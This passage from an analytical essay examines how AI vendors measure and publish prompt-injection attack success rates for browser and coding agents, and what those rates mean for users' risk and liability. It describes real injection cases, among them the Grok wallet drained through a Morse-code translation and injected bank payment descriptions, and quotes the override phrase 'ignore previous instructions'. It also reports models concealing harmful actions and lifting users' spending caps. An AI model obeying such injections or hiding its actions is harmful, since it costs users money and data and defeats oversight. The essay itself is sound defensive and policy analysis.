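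Both results can be true because an attack success rate is an average over the attacks in a test, while a real attacker needs only one that works. If one technique in 1,000 succeeds 80% of the time and the rest never do, a test that tries them all equally often will have a success rate of 0.08%, but an attacker who knows the right technique will succeed 80% of the time. Rehberger looked for a technique that would work against auto mode, while the commissioned test used attacks tuned on an older model.

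Willison's attack also seems to fall outside what the commissioned test was designed to measure. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) first presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Three days later, Willison agreed with a commenter that it was not a classic injection, because the model never follows malicious instructions from a website. All 720 attempts in the test relied on planted instructions. The distinction will not matter to a user who loses data, but it means the test's zero success rate never covered this kind of attack.

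Another figure in Anthropic's announcement better indicates what auto mode could miss. A separate study measured how often people approved a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Human reviewers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than a tired human does, but about one in nine would still have got through.

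Anthropic told Rehberger, by his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature and not a guarantee. For real protection, it recommended isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access. Crosley agrees with this view, and Rehberger gives much the same advice. The advice is sound, but customers would have found it more useful in the August announcement, next to the reported figure of zero, than in a reply to Rehberger after he had broken the feature.

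### Keeping a figure up to date

A published rate can go out of date when nobody is clearly responsible for updating it. On 21 November 2026, Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome still gave the rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, a model from May. Anthropic's *Release notes* list seven later launches of Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models up to early October, and Fable 5.2 followed in November.

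Readers cannot confirm that the figure matches the extension's current default model, because Anthropic doesn't seem to name one. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* mentions only that the extension works with all public models. In Claude Code, which can also control the extension, Anthropic (2026) made Sonnet 5 the default for several subscription plans around the start of July. For months, the help page has described a model other than the default for those users.

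The wording around the figure is even older. In the copy from early 2026, the same two sentences appear with Opus 4.5 as the model and a rate of approximately 1%. Anthropic apparently changed only the model's name and the number, which would explain why the page seems to describe the November 2025 test even if the 0.08% comes from a newer one. The current version also lacks the early version's link to a post with more details.

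Reusing the text has led Anthropic to make a claim that its own results contradict. It tells users that Opus 4.8 is significantly more robust to prompt injection "than previous models", which was true of Opus 4.5 when it came out. But in its May system card, Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in robustness, so at least one previous model was more robust.

A duty to update could prevent most of these problems with little extra work, since Anthropic already tests new models for their system cards. The vendor would publish each rate with the test date, model version, safeguards, permission mode, and attack set edition. When one of these no longer matched what customers get by default, the vendor would replace the rate or mark it as out of date. It would also keep the old rates visible so customers could see whether an update had made the product easier to attack.

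Vendors already do some of this in their technical documents. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a change log, which matters because the document has late additions such as the dots appendix. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card has a change log at the front that lists corrections as small as a wrong figure number in a caption. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic promised to add the results of a bug bounty once they were available. The bounty awards outsiders prizes for successful attacks.

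Anthropic takes less care with the documents that ordinary users are more likely to read. The extension's release notes list new shortcuts, notifications and changes of default model, but no attack success rates. A line giving the rate under each change of model would have shown users in October 2025 how Haiku 4.5 compared with the model it replaced.

New attacks are harder to deal with because they can make a rate obsolete even when the product has not changed. A vendor cannot rerun its whole test every time someone publishes an attack, but it could retest at fixed intervals, perhaps quarterly, and add a dated note whenever a public attack succeeds against a configuration it has advertised. For example, Anthropic could have noted beside the zero in 720 that a researcher had since broken auto mode with a kind of attack the test did not include.

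## From a test rate to a user's own risk

An attack success rate is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent encounters it. A user's risk also depends on how often their agent encounters attacks and how much harm a successful attack does.

### The exposure formula

Suppose a user gives her agent n tasks a year. The encounter rate, q, is the chance that the agent meets an attack during any one task. The success rate, p, is the chance that an attack works when the agent meets it, which an attempt-level rate estimates. A single task then ends in a successful attack with probability q × p, and the chance of at least one successful attack in the year is

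1 − (1 − qp)^n.

The table gives this chance for 2,000 tasks a year, or about eight per working day. The number of tasks and the encounter rates are illustrative. The success rates are the 11.2% from the Claude for Chrome pilot, the roughly 1% that Anthropic reported in November 2025, and the 0.08% on its current help page.

| Tasks that meet an attack | p = 11.2% | p = 1% | p = 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
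| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.016% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 18% | 1.6% |

A user of the pilot when attacks were rare (2.2%) would run about the same risk as a user of the current product when attacks were common (1.6%). The attack success rate is 140 times as high for the pilot, but a hundredfold rise in attacks offsets most of that difference. The published rates cover only p, so a user can't tell from them which row of the table applies to her.

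The formula assumes that every task carries the same risk and that the outcomes are independent. Neither is quite true. At an encounter rate of 1 in 100, the agent meets about 20 attacks a year. If all 20 were the same hidden line in a newsletter, and the agent either always obeyed it or never did, the yearly risk at p = 1% would be about 1%, not 18%. Encounter rates also differ a great deal between users. The rate may be near zero for someone whose agent only works on two trusted sites, and high for a recruiter whose agent reads strangers' CVs all day.

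A user with a 0.2% yearly risk would expect one successful attack in about 500 years and might reasonably ignore it, but a vendor with a million such users should expect about 2,000 victims a year. That average holds even if the attacks are not independent, but the timing may be very uneven, because one malicious message on a popular site could lead to thousands of successful attacks in an afternoon.

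### How common attacks are on the web

The best estimate of how common prompt injections are on the web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Of the 1.2 billion pages searched, 9,676 contained a real injection, or about one in 124,000.

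Few of these injections were meant to steal anything. Site operators had written about 80% of them, often to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Two more sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections, more than half of which were meant to make the AI system produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to extract secrets or confidential instructions. Even if all ten pages were in Common Crawl, they would make up one in 120 million of its pages.

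If each task opened ten random pages, about one task in 12,400 would encounter an injection of some kind, which is close to the table's first row. But people don't browse at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites. For a user who stays on well-known sites, the encounter rate for harmful injections in ordinary web pages is probably far below 1 in 10,000.

Khodayari and colleagues reasonably treat this as a lower bound. Their search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. The archive leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site could show an injection only to AI agents. The encounter rate also depends on how the agent reads a page. About 70% of the injections were in places a browser never displays, such as code comments, so an agent working from screenshots would not see them.

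The attacks in the archive are also much cruder than the ones in vendors' tests. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models, in four page formats, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and closed-source models such as GPT did so in 5 of 800 (0.6%). The study didn't test complete agents, but it shows why q and p have to describe the same attacks. Multiplying the frequency of amateur pranks by the success rate of professional red-teamers doesn't give the risk from either group.

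A common argument leaves out the encounter rate. In a Gray Swan post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) warns that a 0.5% success rate is serious because agents may process thousands of external inputs a day. But the 0.5% is a share of attacks, and most inputs are harmless. An agent that read 1,000 random web pages a day would encounter one of Khodayari's injections about every four months. At a 0.5% success rate, one would succeed about every 68 years. The warning makes more sense for a company with thousands of agents, or for an agent that attackers have singled out.

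#### Whether attacks are becoming more common

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports Google's scan of several editions of the same archive. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to help or deter AI readers. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages. At that pace, malicious injections would take about six years to become 1,000 times as common.

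The growth could easily speed up. Google expects more attacks because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

Security companies have found pages with plainly criminal aims. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). One page had instructions for the agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text that pushed agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* includes payloads for financial fraud and stealing access keys.

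These cases prove that such attacks exist, but not that a user is likely to encounter one. Unit 42 reports that 6.2% of the attacks it detected sought unauthorised transactions and 14.2% sought to destroy data. Without the number of pages scanned, nobody can turn these shares into an encounter rate.

### Attacks in email

Email matters more than the open web for an agent with access to a mailbox, because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. There is less evidence on email, and it comes from companies that sell protection.

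Microsoft (2026) built a detector for messages that contain certain invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide instructions to an AI system. It flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft read a sample and found no instructions to an AI. Ordinary phishers were using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words. Counting every flagged message as a prompt injection would therefore have greatly overstated the number of injections. The result does not show that injections in email are rare, because the detector covered only one hiding technique.

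Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, wrote in May 2026 that they seldom saw the kind of injection that makes headlines. They put it at "less than 1%" but did not say of what. They thought attacks on agents that manage a mailbox were mostly demonstrations and would remain so until such agents became common. OpenAI's dots and similar products have since brought widespread use closer.

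In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) added in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime saw were aimed at AI security scanners. In one campaign, a phishing email contained hidden text made to look like data from the user's browser, apparently to distract the scanner from the malicious link. A user can lose her password this way without running an agent, and no published rate for a browser agent includes that risk.

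### Documented losses

In the best-documented loss, an attacker emptied a cryptocurrency wallet tied to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in May 2026. The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked transfers, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. The translation was an order to send 3 billion tokens, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that takes instructions on X, carried it out.

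The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. According to the security company Giskard (2026), about 80% of the money came back after holders of the token tracked down the attacker. The wallet did not belong to an ordinary customer, so the case provides little evidence of how often customers lose money, but it shows that the loss can be as large as the amount the agent has permission to spend.

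In a second case, if the reports are right, the people harmed had not chosen to use an agent. Borecraft's *Instagram's AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers' passwords* (2026), a hedged blog post, says that attackers persuaded Meta's support assistant to attach their own email addresses to valuable Instagram accounts and reset the passwords. The formula would give these victims a risk of zero because they assigned the agent no tasks.

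Two unusual cases are far too few to estimate a loss rate from. The small number of known cases is mildly reassuring, given how many people now use AI agents, but victims may not know what happened to them, and companies have little reason to publicise it.

### Why the test rate may be too high or too low

An ordinary attack probably succeeds less often than the test rate suggests, because testers tune their attacks to the scenario and can try many times. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would first have to learn details such as the names of the agent's tools or the ID of a particular email. Most injections in the wild are static text written without this knowledge.

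For a targeted user, the formula can greatly understate the risk, because the attacker decides when she meets an attack. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, demonstrated this in a test at a bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a target €0.02 with an injection in the payment description. When the target asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. They reported no losses.

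An attacker could make 20 such payments for 40 cents. If each had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work about 18% of the time. The encounter rate would hardly change for the average customer, but it would be close to one for the chosen victim. A low average therefore offers little reassurance to executives, journalists and people with large cryptocurrency holdings.

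The test rate can also be too low because it covers only the attacks in the test. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days. Single-round testing also leaves out attackers who respond to the agent over several turns, as a scammer in an email thread could. Dziemian and colleagues did not study such attackers.

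Unit 42 notes that one malicious page can affect many users and systems, so a new technique could harm many people before the vendor adds it to a test.

### Severity and concealment

An attack success rate gives trivial and ruinous actions the same weight. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against one agent and a tenth of those successes are ruinous, while 0.5% succeed against another agent and all of them are ruinous. If a user runs 2,000 tasks a year and 1 in 10,000 tasks contains an attack, the yearly chance of ruin is 0.02% with the first agent and 0.1% with the second, so the second is five times as likely to cause ruin despite its lower published rate.

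Unit 42 sorts attacks into four severity levels. Making an agent print "cabbage" five million times is low, skewing a hiring decision is medium, an unauthorised payment is high, and deleting a database is critical. A vendor could use a similar scale to report how many attacks succeed at each level. But Unit 42 grades an attack by what the attacker wants, regardless of whether it could work. Google found similar commands to delete files and judged them unlikely to succeed, much like the pranks.

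Severity also depends on the user's accounts and permissions, which the vendor can't know in advance. If each successful attack cost $5,000, a 0.2% yearly risk would cost users $10 a year on average, but one user in 500 would lose $5,000 and the rest would lose nothing. A spending cap should limit that loss, but only if the agent can't remove it. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift such caps.

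Concealment makes the harm worse, because a user who doesn't know about an attack can't cancel a payment or change a password in time. In Gray Swan's competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro concealed roughly half of its harmful actions and Claude Opus 4.5 about a quarter. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. They add that a hijacked model may invent a plausible explanation for what it did.

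### What a vendor would have to publish

A user can estimate how many tasks she gives her agent but not how often it encounters an attack, which the vendor is in the best position to find out. Anthropic already measures its classifiers' false alarms in real traffic. It could also publish the number of confirmed injections per million tasks, separately for email and the web. Microsoft's experience shows that someone would first have to read a sample of the flagged messages. The vendor would also need to estimate how many attacks its classifiers miss, for instance by searching a random sample of the traffic they passed.

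The success rate would need to match those encounters. A vendor could collect attacks from real traffic, replay them against the default product, and publish the resulting rate beside the one for adaptive attackers. The first rate would suit most users, and the second those with reason to expect a targeted attack. The vendor should break both rates down by severity and report the share of successful attacks that the agent's final answer concealed. Anthropic did part of this when it reported severity for Fable 5.

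Finally, the vendor could publish the number of users with confirmed losses and the total amount they lost. This would be the most direct check on the whole estimate, but the easiest to misread. A vendor that investigated complaints carefully would find more victims than one that didn't, and so would look worse. For the count to be useful, the vendor would need to describe how it looked for victims, including those who never complained.

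## What people do with the numbers

No published study seems to have tested whether people use an AI agent differently after seeing its attack success rate. Recent user studies cover warnings, permission prompts and the general risks of AI. The best evidence on whether publishing a rate would help anyone comes from research on related subjects such as data leaks, medicines and smart speakers.

### The nearest experiments

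The closest test of a stated probability concerned data leaks. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one personalised by an AI system worth 35. The personalised basket required personal data, which might leak and cost them 30 coins (60 cents) in a later purchase. Some participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others only that it was between 10% and 50%. Comparison groups faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

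The threat of a leak put people off the AI system only when they were given a range instead of an exact figure for how likely it was. With the exact figure, about half of the participants chose the system, whether the possible loss came from a leak or a surcharge. With the range, 56% chose it when the possible loss came from a surcharge, 42% when a leak would expose their preferences, and 34% when a leak would expose their age, gender and income.

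A precise rate may therefore scare away fewer customers than a vague warning without necessarily informing them better. The 30% was each participant's real chance of a loss, but an attack success rate leaves out how often the agent is attacked. A user who reads "0.08%" may feel she knows her risk when most of the uncertainty remains.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on people whose agents were under attack. Each of 303 participants did three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent the researchers had compromised. One group saw a disclaimer at the start, another saw a reminder beside every response, and a third had to acknowledge an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. The share who noticed anything odd, or thought they might have, was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Only 24%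 of users noticed the disclaimer.

The exact rates deserve little weight, because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. But most people didn't notice the attack even with the alert. Participants who missed an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Publishing an attack success rate could also increase trust, because a vendor that measures its failures looks careful.

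Other experiments suggest that warnings change attitudes more than decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a detailed explanation of AI's risks in a 500-person study on health information. The explanation lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found, in a study of 2,610 people, that labels disclosing that an AI system was sycophantic slightly lowered trust in it but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

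People respond to errors they see for themselves. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it generated, and those who saw more errors used it less. Users of a browser agent get almost no such feedback about attacks, because they may go years without meeting one and may not notice one that succeeds. They have to learn the risk from a published rate instead of from experience.

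### Where numbers have helped

The strongest evidence that ordinary people can use published rates comes from medicine. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested a "drug facts box", a short table showing how patients fared with and without a drug. In their first randomised trial, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly better. The advertisements included facts boxes for 109 of the adults and the usual small print for the other 122. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the first group recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the second. Woloshin told WNYC in *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that 68% of people chose the better drug with the box and about 30% without it.

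The second trial was about drugs that prevent heart disease. It had 219 participants, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. With the box, 72% correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% without it. Among those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These gains are so large partly because the usual small print doesn't contain the same information. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of format by giving 2,305 UK residents the same facts as either a table or plain text. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations but did not change which treatment people would recommend. The unchanged recommendations don't count against the table, because neither treatment was clearly better, unlike in the heartburn trial.

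Numbers helped most when people could compare two options that really differed. Someone who reads one attack success rate for one browser agent has nothing to compare it with.

In January 2020, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, asked 1,371 people to imagine buying a smart speaker or light bulb. Each person saw three labels, each with one privacy or security fact. The researchers expected "average time to patch: 1 month" to reassure people, since an industry guideline allows a month for the most severe flaws. Instead, 78% thought it made the device riskier, and 68 of the 122 people who saw it didn't know whether a month was long or short. A few people reasoned that a secure device would not need patches.

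Readers can't tell whether the 11.2% attack success rate from the Claude for Chrome pilot is good if they have nothing to compare it with. They may also conclude that a competitor with no published rate has no problem.

The labels also changed people's sense of risk more than their willingness to buy, partly because some participants cared more about price or features. Security can still affect what people buy when the choice is concrete. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) had 180 people make choices with real financial consequences. In an example from Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), they could take $15 off a speaker with automatic security updates or $35 off one with none. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for better protection. They valued multi-factor authentication least,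 mainly because it is a nuisance to use, so people may also place a low value on agent safeguards that interrupt them.

### How an accurate number can mislead

The same rate can leave different impressions depending on how the vendor words it. Levin and Gaeth (1988) described the same ground beef to some people as 75% lean and to others as 25% fat. People who read "75% lean" rated the beef more favourably. The effect shrank when people tasted the beef but did not disappear.

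OpenAI reports a defender success rate of 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, which is equivalent to an attack success rate of 0.21%. The experiment on "lean" beef labels suggests that readers would judge Astra more favourably from the defender success rate. The wording may matter even more for an agent, because users can't check its security the way they can taste beef. A vendor can reduce this effect by reporting both outcomes, for example "of 10,000 attacks, 21 succeeded and 9,979 failed".

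Readers also confuse a rate with its reverse, or forget which group it applies to. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) studied this by giving 48 doctors four diagnostic problems. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. Many doctors greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

The answer is easier to see in natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So only 8 of the roughly 103 women with a positive result, or about 8%, have cancer. Across the four problems, doctors answered correctly about 10% of the time when given percentages and 46% of the time when given counts.

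Counts also help explain why people learn to ignore security alerts. Suppose an agent does a million tasks and 100 of them contain an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks would raise 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A user who dismissed every alert as false would be right more than nine times in ten.

### The case against relying on disclosure

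The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure usually fails because readers face far more disclosures than they could study, often don't understand them, and don't want to make every decision themselves. Simpler wording doesn't solve this, because readers still have too many disclosures to study. Lawmakers like mandated disclosure anyway because it requires little of them and offends few people.

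AI vendors mostly publish attack success rates voluntarily, but keeping up with them is still a lot of work for readers. A conscientious user of an agent would have to find a help page, read through a system card of more than 200 pages, and check both again after each new model release.

The drug trials are the best evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, since they show that most people can understand a good table. However, the participants had agreed to read the table. Consumers won't pay that much attention to a rate halfway down a help page, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right about how most of them will treat it. Their argument is weaker for a rate that appears when users are making a choice, or that a specialist reads on behalf of many users.

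Disclosure may also make the discloser behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The estimators did not discount the advice enough, and their estimates became less accurate. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had disclosed their incentive, or they may have been compensating for the discount they expected.

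By analogy, a vendor that has published its failure rate might feel freer to release a risky product. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, and the analogy is loose because the advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, while a vendor discloses a measurement that outsiders can challenge. Anthropic published its 11.2% attack success rate while limiting its pilot to 1,000 users, which does not look reckless. The risk seems greater when publication becomes routine and a vendor treats the number as a substitute for fixing the problem.

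### Users as a safeguard

An agent that asks for permission makes its user part of the defence. Anthropic published the most detailed data on how well users fill that role in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

A careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison doesn't show how carefully they look for danger.

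Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

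The testers added very little to auto mode. They blocked only six commands that it allowed, and approved 800 that it blocked. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through. People might do better if they saw only a few prompts a day, but the study did not test that.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting auto mode as a replacement for human approval. The test environment may also have made people look worse than they are, since a bad command there could not destroy their own files. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

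Independent work supports the general finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

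This evidence counts against the common advice that users should watch for attacks themselves. Anthropic told users of Claude Cowork to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, did not think it fair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. It seems too much to ask of many professionals too. The 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though the text was in front of them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, technical experts noticed attacks no more often than other participants, and people who felt confident about spotting problems did little better than those who didn't.

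User supervision therefore reduces a residual rate only slightly. Anthropic measured the pilot's 11.2% in a mode that skipped most confirmations. If users of the default mode had caught 13.6% of the attacks that got through, the rate would have fallen to about 9.7%. This estimate is rough because spotting a dangerous command differs from spotting a hijacked browser, but it suggests that vendors should not count on users to stop many of the remaining attacks.

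Advice that a user can follow once, before anything goes wrong, should work better than advice that depends on her paying attention. For example, she can keep the agent in a separate browser profile with no access to her bank. Vendors could save alerts for a few serious actions that are easy to check. In Li and colleagues' search task, where the answer was easy to verify, the share of participants who noticed an attack rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. In the email task, where the agent leaked private information and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

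### Professional buyers and insurers

A company can employ someone to read system cards, so published rates should matter more to professional buyers than to consumers. There is little evidence yet that they do. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that procurement teams were starting to ask vendors for quantified data on agent security, but it did not name a team or describe a purchase that depended on the answer.

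VentureBeat gives security leaders more useful advice. It suggests asking every vendor for attack success rates by surface and over repeated attempts, and treating missing data as a risk. It also recommends paying for independent attack tests and considering a 30-day check of the vendor's claims before giving an agent more to do.

A company can act on such data in ways that a consumer can't. Against Claude Opus 4.6, attackers with 200 attempts never succeeded in Anthropic's coding test, but they succeeded more than half the time in the computer-use test, even with safeguards on. A security team could reasonably allow the coding agent and ban computer use, and an administrator could apply that decision to every employee. Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default for enterprise customers to give administrators time to review the change.

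The reasons buyers give in public are more practical. Anthropic's announcement describes four companies that use auto mode. Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass permission checks, and Nuro uses it to run research agents overnight. None of the four accounts includes an attack success rate. Anthropic chose these accounts to promote the feature, so they are weak evidence about buyers in general, but a vendor wanting to show that its safety data had won customers could have done so here.

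No insurer has been shown to set premiums or refuse cover based on published attack success rates. An insurer would have good reason to want more information, because it needs to predict losses, and the rate doesn't measure how often attacks happen or what they cost. The rates might be more useful for setting conditions of cover. For example, an insurer could cover a company's coding agents only if the company keeps the tested safeguards on.

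### One disclosure rewritten

Anthropic's August announcement stated that, with auto mode on, "no attack in an independent evaluation was successful against any of our models". This is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it how many attacks the testers tried or what the alternative to auto mode is. The details are there, spread over a post that takes 16 minutes to read. A version that follows the evidence could look like this:

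In tests that Anthropic paid for, users who approved each command themselves stopped about 136 of every 1,000 clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped about 890. None of 720 attacks through planted instructions succeeded against auto mode. Those attacks were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and testers ran them on each of three Claude models in July 2026. Manual approval was not tested against them, and no figures were given for how often either method blocked harmless commands by mistake. The results don't measure how likely a user is to be attacked, and new attacks can also work. In August 2026, a researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts. Users can limit the damage by running Claude Code in an isolated environment without passwords or customer data and by reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

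The table compares two options the reader can choose between, as the drug facts boxes did. It gives both the number of commands stopped and the number let through, so that neither wording dominates. It uses the same base of 1,000 for both options and avoids the "1 in N" format, which Brick and colleagues describe as poorly understood.

The text below the table draws on *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a study of AI-generated estimates of privacy risk. Participants looked at comic-style scenarios, and many thought the characters would struggle to understand how the risks of several disclosures could be combined into one number. The study recommends explaining how the estimate was produced and suggesting ways to lower the risk.

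The rewritten version is still favourable to auto mode because the available results are. The missing row on harmless commands could change some readers' minds, and it would be up to Anthropic to supply it.

Nobody has tested this version on users either. A vendor could easily do so by randomly showing new users the original sentence, the table or neither, then asking a few factual questions and recording which mode they choose, what access they give the agent, and whether they isolate it from the rest of the computer. The vendor should judge the table by how well people understand their options, because counting how many switch on auto mode would measure how persuasive the table is.

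## Whether a published rate shifts legal liability to the user

Suppose a user reads on a vendor's help page that 1% of test attacks on its agent succeed. She turns the agent on and asks it to sort her email. One message contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it. In one version, it sends $5,000 from her bank account to a stranger. In another, it deletes family photographs that she never backed up. In both, she asks the vendor to pay for the loss.

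No court seems to have decided a case like hers. The likely answer depends on contract law, product liability and payment rules, and often differs for the money and the photographs.

### What the user agreed to

The vendor would probably point first to its terms. Anthropic writes on its help page, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf", and lists financial transactions and changes to data among those actions. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user also accepts responsibility for all "Actions" Claude takes on her behalf and acknowledges that they may not work as she intended.

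OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on dots. Google covers its browser agent on a help page, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. All three companies make the user responsible:

| Company | What the user is responsible for | Other terms that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All actions Claude takes on her behalf | Service provided "as is"; liability capped at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
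| OpenAI, dots | Actions dots take, content they share and transactions they make on her behalf | She must supervise the agent, monitor her accounts and promptly report payment errors to her bank |
| Google, auto browse | Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases | Safeguards do not replace her own monitoring |
| Perplexity | Not established | Not established |

If the user pays Anthropic $20 a month, the cap is $120, far below her $5,000 loss. The cap applies whether or not she saw the 1% figure, so publishing the figure adds little to the vendor's protection under the contract. Such terms are common in the industry. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that Replit, which sells an AI coding tool, warns of errors and disclaims responsibility for any loss they cause.

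Google's clause is the broadest because it expressly includes mistakes and unexpected results. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to actions on the user's behalf, and her lawyer could argue that an agent obeying a thief acts on the thief's behalf. This argument has a fair chance because US courts often read an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it. She could also point out that Anthropic's terms describe Actions as based on the user's "Inputs", and she did not write the attacker's email. But the same terms provide that Inputs may include third-party content, which Anthropic could cite in reply.

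It is also unclear whether the help page is part of the contract. Anthropic's terms require users to follow guidelines it posts on its services, but a court might want evidence that she had notice of a support article. She did accept the main terms when she signed up. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such agreements as promises often made "with only half a thought in the distant past", but gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

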